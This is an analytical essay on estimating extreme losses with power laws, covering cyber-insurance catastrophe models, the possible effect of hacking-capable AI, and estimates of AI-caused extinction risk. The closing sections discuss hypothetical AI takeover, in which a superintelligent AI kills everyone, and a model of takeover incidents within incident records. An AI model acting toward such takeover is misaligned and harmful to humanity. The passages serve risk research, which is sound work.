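Without sharing, the probability is (s/x)^a, so sharing among n companies multiplies it by n^(1−a). For 100 companies and a tail index of 0.5, each company becomes ten times as likely to pay an extreme amount. An index of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and an index of 1.24 cuts it to about a third. Sharing makes each company help pay for n times as many losses, but a loss must be n times as large for its share to be the same amount. When a is below 1, losses that large are less than n times as rare, so the probability rises.

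Peters and colleagues tested this with simulated losses for a portfolio split equally among five business sectors. They divided the value at risk of the whole portfolio, which is the loss it exceeds with a stated small probability, by the average value at risk of the separate sectors. A ratio below 1 would mean that pooling reduced the value at risk. The ratios were between 1.55 and 1.87 for quarterly losses and between 1.27 and 1.42 for yearly losses, depending on how they estimated the correlations between sectors. The standard errors were about 0.2 to 0.3, so the evidence that the ratio exceeds 1 is stronger for quarterly losses than for yearly losses.

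Five sectors with identical, independent tails and a tail index of 0.5 would give a ratio of about 5. The simulated ratios are probably lower because the sectors have different tails. If one sector has a much heavier tail than the others, that sector determines both the portfolio's value at risk and the average of the separate figures, and the ratio moves towards 1.

Policy limits make pooling work again. If losses above $1 million are independent and have a tail index of 0.5, then with a policy limit of $100 million, the average payout over 100 losses has a standard deviation of about 16% of its mean. With a limit of $10 billion, the insurer would need about 1,200 losses for the same precision. These figures do not apply if one attack hits many policyholders at once.

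### A finite mean from a maximum loss

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, argue that the mean loss must be finite because no loss can destroy more than the whole value of a bank or company. They also reject the usual practice of fitting a standard power law to the tail, because it gives some probability to losses above that maximum, even if no loss in the data comes close to it.

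Their method transforms the losses before fitting. Let L be the threshold and H the maximum possible loss. A loss Y between them becomes

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

The transformed loss Z has no maximum, because it goes to infinity as Y approaches H. Far below H, the change is tiny. If L is $1 million and H is $10 billion, a loss of $100 million becomes $100.5 million, while a loss of $5 billion becomes $6.9 billion and one of $9.99 billion becomes $69 billion. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto curve to the transformed losses, which may well have an infinite mean, and then converts the result back. The mean of the original losses above L is

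L + (1 − L/H) × ∫₀^∞ P(Z > L + v) × e^(−v/H) dv

Without the factor e^(−v/H), the integral would be the area under the fitted exceedance curve, which is infinite when the tail index is 1 or below. The factor is close to 1 for losses far below H and shrinks towards zero above it, so with it the integral is always finite.

The answer can still depend heavily on H. The next table applies the formula to a power law above $1 million. The index of 0.9 is close to the estimate from Advisen's largest losses, and 1.24 is the French estimate.

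| Maximum loss H | Mean, tail index 0.5 | Mean, tail index 0.9 | Mean, tail index 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $55 million | $10 million | $4.2 million |
| $10 billion | $176 million | $15 million | $4.6 million |
| $100 billion | $560 million | $21 million | $4.8 million |
| $1 trillion | $1.8 billion | $29 million | $5.0 million |

Raising the maximum, H, from $1 billion to $1 trillion multiplies the mean by 32 if the tail index is 0.5, by 2.9 if it is 0.9 and by 1.2 if it is 1.24. If the true index is close to 1, a rough maximum is enough for a useful estimate, and it matters little whether the index is above or below 1. If the index is near 0.5, the method mostly replaces uncertainty about the tail with uncertainty about H.

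How the maximum is imposed matters less. With an index of 0.5 and a maximum of $10 billion, Cirillo and Taleb's method gives a mean of $176 million, capping losses at the maximum gives $199 million, and a truncated power law gives $100 million.

The method works best for a single company, whose accounts or share price give a reasonable value for H. A database such as Advisen covers both small firms and some of the largest companies in the world, so no single maximum suits all of its losses. An analyst could set H separately for each company, but would then need each company's value at the time of the incident.

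A company's value also limits only what its owners can lose. If a firm worth $1 billion causes $20 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt, and its customers, creditors and the public bear most of the cost. An estimate of total harm needs a maximum that includes their losses, which is much harder to find than a company's value.

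## Cyber catastrophes: extrapolating from small events to $200 billion

Pooling works only if losses are mostly independent. A single attack or faulty software update can hit thousands of companies at once, and insurers call the largest of these events cyber catastrophes. Too few have happened for anyone to fit a reliable tail to them alone. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a power law to smaller events with several victims and extends it to losses far above any on record. It estimates that a $200 billion loss happens every 206 years on average.

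### From insurance claims to events

Henderson and colleagues started with cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used Google's Gemini, a language model, to classify each loss as isolated or part of a wider event, based on the claim's description, and to name the event. After merging duplicate names and dropping events with a single victim, they had more than 150 events and over 5,000 claims. They call an event a "cyber kitten" if it cost less than $1 billion and a "cyber cat" otherwise. Their extrapolation depends on the assumption that both kinds follow the same distribution.

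The sorting seems accurate. The researchers checked 300 claims the model had linked to events and found four errors. They found none among 300 claims it had classed as isolated.

The claims do not show the full economic loss, because an insurer pays nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit, and many claims were still open. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed a claim for it. They gave claims more weight in years with fewer claims. This is a sensible correction if the yearly totals changed because insurers had more or fewer customers. But if a year had many claims because it had many attacks, the weighting makes that year's events look too small.

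### The list of 24 catastrophes

The dollar values come from Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026), which lists 24 cyber catastrophes from 1998 to 2024. Each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and had many victims, so the list excludes attacks on single companies. Henderson and colleagues used the list to identify four catastrophes in their claims, to estimate the cost of the largest one, and to check their forecasts against history.

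| Event | Rank by weighted victims | Johansmeyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MOVEit, a hack of file-transfer software, 2023 | 1 | $1.0 billion |
| Change Healthcare, a US medical payments company, 2024 | 2 | $1.6 billion |
| CrowdStrike, a faulty security update, 2024 | 3 | $1.7 billion |
| CDK Global, a supplier of software to car dealers, 2024 | 7 | $1.0 billion |

All four are among the ten events with the most victims, which suggests that events with more victims tend to cost more. Among the four, however, cost does not rise with the number of victims. MOVEit had the most victims and was one of the two cheapest.

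Johansmeyer acknowledges that the loss estimates are weak. He collected 93 from 20 sources, many of which were popular articles about the worst computer viruses. Ten events had only one estimate or several identical ones that may have shared a source. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he found only a range from $250 million to "several billion". He chose $1 billion and described the choice as little better than guesswork.

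The years 1998 to 2004 also account for 14 of the 24 events on the list and 82% of the losses. Seven of the ten events that cost at least $10 billion in 2025 dollars happened in those seven years, and the other three happened in the next 20. In an earlier article, Johansmeyer concluded that the "big one" had probably already happened. If the estimates are right, the drop in the frequency of these large events is unlikely to be due to chance. But many of the large early figures come from one firm, Mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear about cyber risks.

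A power law fitted to the 24 losses gives a rough comparison with the claims data. The Hill estimator gives a tail index of 0.50 (standard error 0.10) for losses above $800 million and 1.0 (standard error 0.3) for the ten losses above $10 billion. A power law has a finite mean only if its tail index is above 1, so the list isn't enough to determine whether the mean is finite.

### The fitted curve

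For the weighted victim counts, Henderson and colleagues report a density exponent of 1.74, so the tail index is 0.74. A tenfold increase in size therefore divides the exceedance probability by 10^0.74, or about 5.5. Their printed equation for this step mistakenly gives the remaining share as 10^(−1.74), which would be 0.018, a 55-fold drop. The answer they print, 0.183, is correct for an exponent of −0.74, so the error does not affect their results.

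They tested the fit with the same simulation method that Clauset and Woodard used for terrorist attacks. The power law passed, with a p-value of 0.524. When they refitted the curve to 10,000 bootstrap resamples, the p-value averaged 0.41.

They then compared the power law with a lognormal and with a power law with a cutoff, which multiplies the density by e^(−λx) and so makes very large events much rarer. The likelihood ratio averaged −0.638 against the lognormal and −0.341 against the cutoff curve. The negative values mean that both alternatives fitted slightly better, but the differences were well within chance variation. The cutoff curve could not have fitted worse than the pure power law, because the two are identical when λ is zero.

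Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law, partly because they wanted a worst case. Under their fit, an event 100 times the size of MOVEit is 30 times rarer than one the size of MOVEit. The lognormal in the opening dollar example has the same local tail index, 0.74, at $10 million, but it makes incidents 100 times larger than that 100 times rarer. If the frequency of events above MOVEit's size fell in the same way, the return period for an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would be about 420 years instead of 127.

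### An expected loss that depends on the cap

Because the tail index is below 1, the fitted curve has an infinite mean. Each tenfold range of loss sizes adds about 1.8 times (10^0.26) as much to the expected loss as the range below it.

The next table shows the expected harm from events at least as large as MOVEit. The calculation uses Henderson and colleagues' estimate that such an event happens every 4.2 years, and a cost of $2 billion for MOVEit, the figure they use for their upper estimate.

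| Largest loss counted for one event | Capped mean per event | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $2 trillion | $41 billion | $9.7 billion |
| $20 trillion | $79 billion | $19 billion |

For comparison, Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) cites a forecast of $16.6 billion for worldwide cyber insurance premiums in 2026. Insurers cover only part of the economic loss, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the same fitted curve can make large events look like a modest share of the market or larger than all of it, depending only on the cap. The return period for a $200 billion loss doesn't reflect this difference, because it doesn't depend on how far above $200 billion a loss could go.

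### What a 206-year return period means

For each of the 10,000 refits, Henderson and colleagues multiplied the yearly number of events above the threshold by the fitted chance that an event reaches a given size, and converted the result into a return period. They then averaged these return periods. The last column below instead starts from 4.2 years and uses only the best-fitting index, 0.74.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average return period | Standard deviation | 4.2 years extended with an index of 0.74 |
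|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 2.9 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 27.8 years | 40.2 | 23 years |
| 100 | 205.9 years | 621.0 | 127 years |
| 250 | 474.1 years | 1,904.4 | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 906.1 years | 4,486.4 | 697 years |

For an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, the published average return period is 206 years, while the best-fitting tail index of 0.74 gives 4.2 × 5.5 × 5.5, or about 127 years. The difference comes mainly from averaging return periods across refits. Suppose there were only two refits, with tail indices of 0.54 and 0.94, and both had a MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years. At 100 times the size, the first gives a return period of 50 years and the second gives 319. Their average is 185 years, well above 127, even though the two indices average 0.74.

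Averaging the yearly rates gives a very different result. The first refit implies a 2% chance per year and the second 0.3%. If both are equally credible, the chance for next year is about 1.15%, or a return period of 87 years. An insurer or government that wants to know how likely the event is should average the rates. Clauset and Woodard took the equivalent approach for terrorism, averaging probabilities across their refits.

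Averaging return periods gives the most weight to the refits with the lightest tails, which make catastrophes look rarest. The effect grows with event size. Within each refit, every tenfold increase in size multiplies the return period by the same factor, but the published averages rise 6.6-fold from 1 to 10 times MOVEit and 7.4-fold from 10 to 100 times. A reader could mistake this steepening for evidence that the tail bends downwards.

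The refitted return periods vary widely, with a standard deviation of 621 years, three times their average of 206. If they followed a lognormal distribution, the average rate would be one event every 20 years. That interval is probably too short, because a few refits with extremely light tails could account for much of the spread. The published figures don't allow a better calculation, but they do show that 206 years is at the optimistic end of the range and shouldn't be called a worst case.

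The 906-year average for 1,000 times MOVEit has a separate problem, because an average of power-law return periods must grow at least as fast at large sizes as at smaller ones. If the averages for 100 and 250 times are right, the average for 1,000 times should be at least 1,670 years, so 906 years cannot come from the same set of pure power laws.

Henderson and colleagues draw a reassuring comparison with natural disasters, two of which cost more than $200 billion in the last 20 years. The comparison holds at this size, because a $200 billion cyber loss would be rarer than a natural disaster of the same cost even if its return period were only 20 years. It is less reassuring for larger losses.

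### From victims to dollars

The fitted curve describes the number of victims, so forecasting losses in dollars also requires a cost estimate. Johansmeyer estimated that MOVEit cost $1 billion. Henderson and colleagues used $2 billion for their upper estimate, rounding up from the $1.7 billion cost of CrowdStrike, the most expensive of the four catastrophes. They then assumed that an event with 100 times as many victims would cost 100 times as much.

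Other published estimates for MOVEit run from $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion. They come from multiplying the number of exposed records by $165, an average cost per record from IBM. Johansmeyer gives good reasons to reject them. The method implies that Wilton Re, a fairly small reinsurer, lost $198 million, or nearly 80% of its yearly premium income, but the company announced no such loss. Several insurers and reinsurers also suggested to him informally that the insured loss was about $700 million, and agreed that the economic loss was below $1 billion. The lower figure is therefore much more plausible, though it depends on private conversations that other researchers can't check.

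The assumption that cost grows in proportion to the number of victims is harder to assess. The cost per victim could fall as events grow, as the cost per record does for data breaches. It could also rise if victims have to compete for the same specialists, because a company that has to wait for help will usually be offline for longer. Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that the Israeli response firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October 2026 as in the first half of the year.

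If cost grows as the number of victims raised to the power b, the tail index in dollars is 0.74/b. The next table starts from the 127-year estimate and changes one assumption at a time. The alternative tail indices, 0.5 and 1.0, are the two values from Johansmeyer's list.

| Assumption changed | Return period of a $200 billion loss |
|---|---|
| None (index 0.74, MOVEit cost $2 billion, b = 1) | 127 years |
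| Tail index of 0.5 | 42 years |
| Tail index of 1.0 | 420 years |
| MOVEit cost $1 billion | 212 years |
| MOVEit cost $15.8 billion | 27 years |
| Cost per victim rises with size (b = 1.2) | 72 years |
| Cost per victim falls with size (b = 0.8) | 297 years |

A pure power law gives the most pessimistic estimate of the three curves Henderson and colleagues compared, but only if its exponent and the estimated cost of the MOVEit breach are right. A power law with an index of 0.74 is less pessimistic than one with an index of 0.5, and it may not be possible to distinguish them from the data. A worst-case estimate would need to combine the heaviest plausible tail with the highest plausible cost per victim.

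Henderson and colleagues think their curve is probably too pessimistic, because people react to a spreading attack. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers to avoid infection. Such reactions could well produce a cutoff, but nobody has estimated the size at which it would begin. They also do little to limit the harm from a faulty update that reaches every customer within minutes.

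The number of potential victims is a firmer limit. An event with 100 times as many victims as MOVEit is possible only if MOVEit hit no more than 1% of the insured organisations. Once every insured organisation is a victim, losses can grow only if the cost per victim rises, which the curve fitted to victim counts doesn't measure.

The historical check also depends on the assumed cost of MOVEit. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, three events since 2005 have cost at least ten times as much. A return period of 27.8 years implies an average of fewer than one such event in that time, and a 4% chance of three or more. If MOVEit cost $2 billion, the threshold rises to $20 billion, which no event since 2005 has reached, and that is consistent with the forecast. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the link between victims and costs is inexact and consider the result plausible. However, 20 years of history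 provides little evidence about the frequency of events this rare.

### Scenarios without a fitted tail

Other researchers estimate extreme losses by describing an event and calculating its effects. *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios* (Eling, Elvedi and Falco, 2023) does this for six scenarios with a single model of the economy. The analyst chooses how much of each sector an attack disables and how quickly the sector recovers. The model calculates the output lost in other sectors that depend on the disabled ones. The estimated losses ranged from $0.7 billion to $35 billion, which the researchers consider insurable.

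Eling's later article, *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, gives a wider range. It estimates that an attack on US hospitals would cost $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, depending mainly on how long recovery takes. Eling equates the upper figure to 0.3% of yearly US output, although it is nearer 0.2% of output today. The article estimates that a failure of a major cloud provider would cost only $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion, because service would return fairly quickly.

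The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 to 14 November 2026 provides a rough check on the cloud scenario. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects estimates of the insured loss. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports that the investment manager Euler ILS allowed for up to $1 billion. These figures exclude uninsured losses and are not limited to the United States, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the loss in the scenario.

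Older scenario studies disagree far more. Henderson and colleagues cite a range of 0.2% to 2% of yearly output, which would be about $60 billion to $600 billion for the United States today. Some global scenarios are much higher. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system causes $3.5 trillion in losses over five years. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Stress Test Scenario* estimates that sabotage of a widely used database product would reduce world output by $4.5 trillion to $15 trillion, also over five years.

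The fitted power law can attach a return period to each of these losses, again with MOVEit at $2 billion.

| Scenario | Loss | Return period under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss in the 2023 study by Eling and colleagues | $35 billion | 35 years |
| Hospital attack, upper estimate | $62 billion | 53 years |
| Lloyd's, attack on the financial system | $3.5 trillion | 1,050 years |
| Cambridge, most extreme version | $15 trillion | 3,100 years |

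The highest of these losses is more than 400 times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because some studies count losses in one country and others count them worldwide, and some include several years of lost growth. The rest comes from assumptions about how far the damage spreads and how long it lasts. Scenario writers choose these assumptions, so actual losses could exceed even the largest scenario's.

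Scenarios have one advantage over the power law, which is that critics can dispute their specific assumptions, such as hospitals recovering within three weeks, and analysts can improve them with evidence from real attacks. The power law gives a probability, which the scenarios lack, but it doesn't explain how a $15 trillion loss could occur. An analyst could use the scenarios to decide the largest loss the power law should allow.

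### Have hacking-capable AI models changed the curve?

The claims data end in 2024, before AI models became highly capable at hacking. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared in April 2026, solved 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better still a few weeks later.

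Such models could make large events more common in several ways, which would affect the tail differently. The next table shows three possible changes to the power law with an index of 0.74.

| Change | Return period at MOVEit's size | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 years | 23 years | 127 years | 697 years |
| Twice as many events | 2.1 years | 12 years | 63 years | 348 years |
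| Every event twice as large | 2.5 years | 14 years | 76 years | 417 years |
| Tail index falls to 0.6 | 4.2 years | 17 years | 67 years | 265 years |

A change in shape is the most dangerous for the largest losses. It is also the hardest to notice, because the rate of MOVEit-sized events stays the same. A change in frequency is easy to confuse with a change in size because, under a power law with this index, doubling the number of events has exactly the same effect on the tail as making every event 2.55 times larger.

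The evidence that cyber incidents have become more frequent is fairly strong. Most of the 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed saw dramatic increases in breaches in October 2026, and many put the rise at 30% to 100% (Satter). Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal. If the incidents were independent, chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) reports that Tokio Marine received three times as many cyber claims as usual in October.

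The figures cover only one month, and some firms saw about as many incidents as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). It is also hard to say how much of the increase AI caused. Marsh attributes a significant number of the incidents to AI, but *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the insurer's warning that AI's role in a loss is often undocumented and that insurers file most such losses under other headings. The counts also do not separate isolated attacks from events with many victims, so more incidents may not mean more catastrophes.

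There is less evidence that losses have become larger. Tokio Marine expects its losses for the year to stay within its original plan despite the tripling in claims, though this could change as claims settle. The clearest sign of greater severity is the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. That is more than the combined cost of the four catastrophes of 2023 and 2024, but it was an attack on a single company, so neither Johansmeyer's list nor the claims-based curve would include it.

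It is still unclear whether the shape of the tail has changed. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argue that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that worries catastrophe modellers, though it probably raises both frequency and severity. The modelling firm CyberCube, quoted by Artemis, is more concerned. It warns that many companies now rely on the same few providers of computing power, cloud services and AI models, so one failure could affect more of them at once.

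AI could also make the tail heavier by finding flaws in software that many organisations share. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language. An attacker who found such a flaw first could attack a very large number of victims at once. But the researchers' discovery gave defenders a chance to fix the flaws, so on balance AI could make the tail either heavier or lighter.

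Collecting enough claims data to determine the shape of the tail will take a long time. An analyst would need roughly 110 events above the threshold to distinguish a tail index of 0.6 from one of 0.74 with reasonable confidence, but Henderson and colleagues found just over 150 events of all sizes in five years. If events became twice as frequent, this would take less time, but in the meantime a curve fitted to 2020–2024 could be wrong about both the rate of the largest losses and the shape of their distribution.

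## AI disasters that have not happened: extrapolation and expert judgment

The cyber estimate relied on extending a curve to 100 times the size of the largest event in the claims. An AI disaster that killed most of humanity would be millions of times deadlier than any AI incident on record. Researchers have estimated its probability either by using a curve from other disasters or by asking people for their judgment, and the estimates differ by factors of thousands.

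### An argument from the sizes of wars

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, put one such argument to a correspondent in an online discussion. The correspondent had guessed that AI has a 30% chance of causing human extinction, and that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Grilo reasoned as follows:

1. Together, the two guesses imply a 6% chance of extinction within ten years.
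2. Battle deaths per war follow a power law with a tail index of 1.60, the average of several published fits.
3. Under that curve, a toll ten times larger is 10^(−1.60), or 2.5%, as likely.
4. AI disasters follow a curve of the same shape.
5. Extinction means ten times as many deaths as the loss of a tenth of humanity. The chance of losing at least a tenth is therefore 6% divided by 2.5%, or 239%.

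No probability can exceed 100%, so Grilo concluded that 6% must be far too high. His own estimate for the next ten years is below one in a million.

The index of 1.60 is very probably a density exponent, which would make the tail index 0.60. Clauset's figures for interstate wars are similar, with a tail index of 0.53 and a density exponent of 1.53. Grilo's other work also supports the lower tail index. He fitted a power law to yearly conflict deaths and got an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year. At the rate of wars in Clauset's data, a tail index of about 0.55 reproduces that risk, while a tail index of 1.60 gives about 1 in 17 billion.

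The division in step 5 also needs a correction. A tail index describes how often events of different sizes happen relative to each other, so the division gives an expected number of events, which can exceed 1. A 6% chance corresponds to 0.062 expected events. Dividing that by 2.5% gives about 2.5 expected events, or a 91% chance of at least one.

The next table repeats the calculation with other indices. The index of 1 comes from *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, which finds that disasters killing at least 1% of the population become rarer roughly in proportion to their size.

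| Tail index | A tenfold larger toll is | Grilo's division | Chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 (Grilo) | 2.5% as likely | 239% | 91% |
| 1.0 (historical catastrophes) | 10% as likely | 60% | 46% |
| 0.60 (1.60 read as a density exponent) | 25% as likely | 24% | 22% |

With an index of 0.60, the contradiction disappears, but the argument still has some force. The correspondent put the chance of an AI disaster killing about a tenth of humanity at only about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who accepts both that figure and the 6% has to reject the power law. Grilo also notes that real tails should fall faster than a power law near the top, since no disaster can kill more than everyone. That would make extinction rarer relative to smaller disasters, which would raise the 22%.

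### A power law through two forecasts

Grilo based another estimate on predictions about small AI catastrophes from Metaculus, a forecasting site, rather than on wars. He fitted a power law to the predictions and got a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes human extinction before 2100.

Two Metaculus questions show how such a fit works. In January 2025, 136 forecasters on *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave an 80% chance to an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In December 2024, 37 forecasters on the other question gave a 25% chance to an event with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. These chances correspond to 1.61 and 0.29 expected events, so the larger kind is 5.6 times rarer.

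The tail index depends on whether the answers are based on the death threshold or the dollar threshold. Between the two questions, the death threshold rises tenfold, which gives an index of 0.75, while the dollar threshold rises 200-fold, which gives 0.32. The next table shows each curve extended to 8 billion deaths, with a constant yearly rate until 2100 and, for the dollar curve, a value of $10 million per death.

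| Unit | Chance used for the larger event | Tail index | Chance of extinction before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 25% | 0.75 | 0.002% |
| Dollars | 25% | 0.32 | 4.6% |
| Deaths | 8% | 1.29 | about 1 in 800 million |
| Deaths | 60% | 0.24 | 18% |

The first row is close to Grilo's 0.004%. Switching from deaths to dollars raises the estimate about 2,000-fold. The last two rows use the ends of the range that Metaculus displayed around its 25%. Their results range from negligible to alarming because extrapolating over almost seven powers of ten magnifies any disagreement about the starting slope.

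### How much weight a tiny estimate deserves

Grilo's correspondent replied that uncertainty about the index should raise the estimate. The table supports this. If the three indices based on deaths are equally credible, the average chance of extinction before 2100 is about 6%, and almost all of that comes from the index with the heaviest tail.

The correspondent also argued that even with 99% confidence in Grilo's model, the estimate would depend mostly on other models. If the remaining 1% goes to a model in which the chance of extinction is 10%, the combined chance is about 0.104%, which is 26 times Grilo's figure.

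Grilo argued against this kind of averaging in his work on wars. He fitted 111 types of curve to conflict deaths and took the median of their extinction risks, about 6 in 100 trillion a year. In one example, 33 of the curves had an average risk of about 1 in 9 trillion. Adding one curve with a risk of 0.02% raised the average to 6 in a million. He thought one outlier should not have so much influence and suggested giving it almost no weight.

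Grilo is right that a plain average gives an implausible curve too much weight, but a median is also flawed because it depends on which curves a software package happens to include. Each curve should be weighted by how well it fits and whether a plausible process could produce it. Fit alone was little help here, because Grilo's best power law explained 99.7% of the variation in the tail and gave a risk of 0.0122% a year, while his best generalized Pareto curve explained 99.8% and gave a risk of exactly zero.

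The data behind such fits are also rough. For *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo assumed that the historical catalogue captured 4% of conflict deaths in 1400 and 90% in 1900. He based these figures on guesses described in their source as little better than wild. He agrees that it would make no sense to put the risk from AI as low as his median estimate for wars.

### One process or several

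Grilo assumes in both estimates that small and large AI disasters come from the same process. His correspondent doubted this, and expected a superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or nobody. An AI system that could defeat all human resistance would have little reason to stop after killing a tenth of the population, and a weaker one would fail early. The distribution of deaths would then have two peaks, with few disasters in between.

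Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, seems to hold a similar view. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, he apparently wrote that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. He thought the most likely exception was a pandemic that someone creates with the help of a less capable AI. Another user asked which variable makes the death toll jump from zero to everyone, and the two-peak view depends on the answer.

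*The curve of AI death* instead recommends starting from a power law, because plagues, wars and financial disasters seem to follow one. It considers the arguments for a nearly all-or-nothing curve too speculative to justify moving so far from a power law.

A simple model shows why incident records can't settle this. Suppose a share q of AI incidents are takeovers that kill everyone, and the rest follow an ordinary curve. For any toll x below the whole population,

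P(severity > x) = (1 − q) × P(ordinary incident > x) + q

Data on small incidents determine the ordinary curve but provide almost no information about q, the probability that any given incident is a takeover. If q were 1 in 100,000, there would be a 98.5% chance that a record of 1,500 incidents contained no takeover. Yet the AI Incident Database has recently added about 600 entries a year, and at that rate the same q would give a 6% chance of a takeover within ten years. The value of q would also change as AI systems become more capable, so older incidents may be irrelevant to estimating it.

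Sornette introduced the term "dragon-kings" for extreme events that arise from a different mechanism than smaller events and are larger or more frequent than the smaller events' power law would predict. *The Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (2017) gives an example with two models of cascading failures. In the first, failures spread by simple contagion, where one failed neighbour can be enough to bring down a component, and cascade sizes follow the power law typical of a system near its critical point. The second adds complex contagion, where a component fails only after several of its neighbours have failed. Most cascades still die out, but those that get past a certain point tend to bring down much of the system.

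According to the same paper, researchers have linked dragon kings to systems whose parts are tightly coupled and very similar. AI could plausibly meet both conditions if millions of copies of one model run on connected networks and share the same flaws. This makes a dragon king possible but does not show that one exists.

A large gap between the largest event and the second largest would be statistical evidence that the largest is an outlier, too big to fit the power law that describes the rest. Under a power law with tail index a, the chance that the largest event is more than r times the second largest is r^(−a). The September 11 attack on New York was 5.5 times as deadly as the next deadliest attack, and with a tail index of 1.4 the chance of so large a gap is 9%, so the attack isn't clearly an outlier. With a heavier tail, the gap has to be much larger. At an index of 0.5, the largest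 event would have to be 400 times the second largest for that chance to fall to the usual 5% threshold.

Nobody could use this test on extinction, so the evidence would have to concern the mechanism. Experiments in closed environments could support the two-process view if a small increase in a model's abilities, or in the number of connected copies, turned contained failures into uncontrolled ones. If the harm from real incidents grew steadily as models improved, that would be weak evidence against the view, because a threshold might still lie ahead. An absence of medium-sized disasters would be ambiguous, because it is expected under both the two-process view and a single light-tailed process.

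In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 241 people estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity would kill 95% or more. The community figure was 45%, but forecasters were divided, with a range of 13% to 86%. A power law with an index of 0.60 would give 26%, so the 45% suggests a flatter tail than that of wars. A power law with an index of 0.36 would also produce 45%, so the figure isn't evidence of two peaks.

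### What the MIT survey measured

Expert surveys do not require fitting a curve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

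For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels described earlier, according to how likely they thought each level was from 2025 to 2030. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm, which could mean more than 1 million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

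| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson summarises the results for the top three risks as a 7% to 22% chance of catastrophic outcomes and a 30% to 50% chance of severe or worse ones. The catastrophic range seems to combine two scenarios, business as usual and precautions, because 7% matches the estimate for competitive dynamics with precautions. Under business as usual alone, the chance of catastrophe from each of the three risks is about 17% to 22%.

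It is tempting to set these figures beside the share of recorded incidents that are catastrophic, but the two measure different things. If a share s of incidents is catastrophic and N independent incidents happen in five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − s)^N

A 21.5% chance of a catastrophe corresponds to a rate of one in 4,100 incidents if there are 1,000 incidents, and one in 413,000 if there are 100,000. The rate is much higher in the June 2026 export of the AI Incident Tracker, where ten of 1,498 incidents (0.67%) were graded level 5 for financial harm. If those grades were right, 1,000 further incidents would almost certainly include another catastrophe.

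The experts may have been estimating total harm rather than the harm from single incidents. The survey question was about the harm from a risk over five years, and some participants added up losses across the economy. One wrote that the impact of biased decisions was "sure to exceed $2 billion annually". Ten thousand separate losses of $10 million would reach the $100 billion threshold without any catastrophic incident. The top level also includes outcomes that are not naturally measured in dollars or deaths, such as irreversible authoritarian rule.

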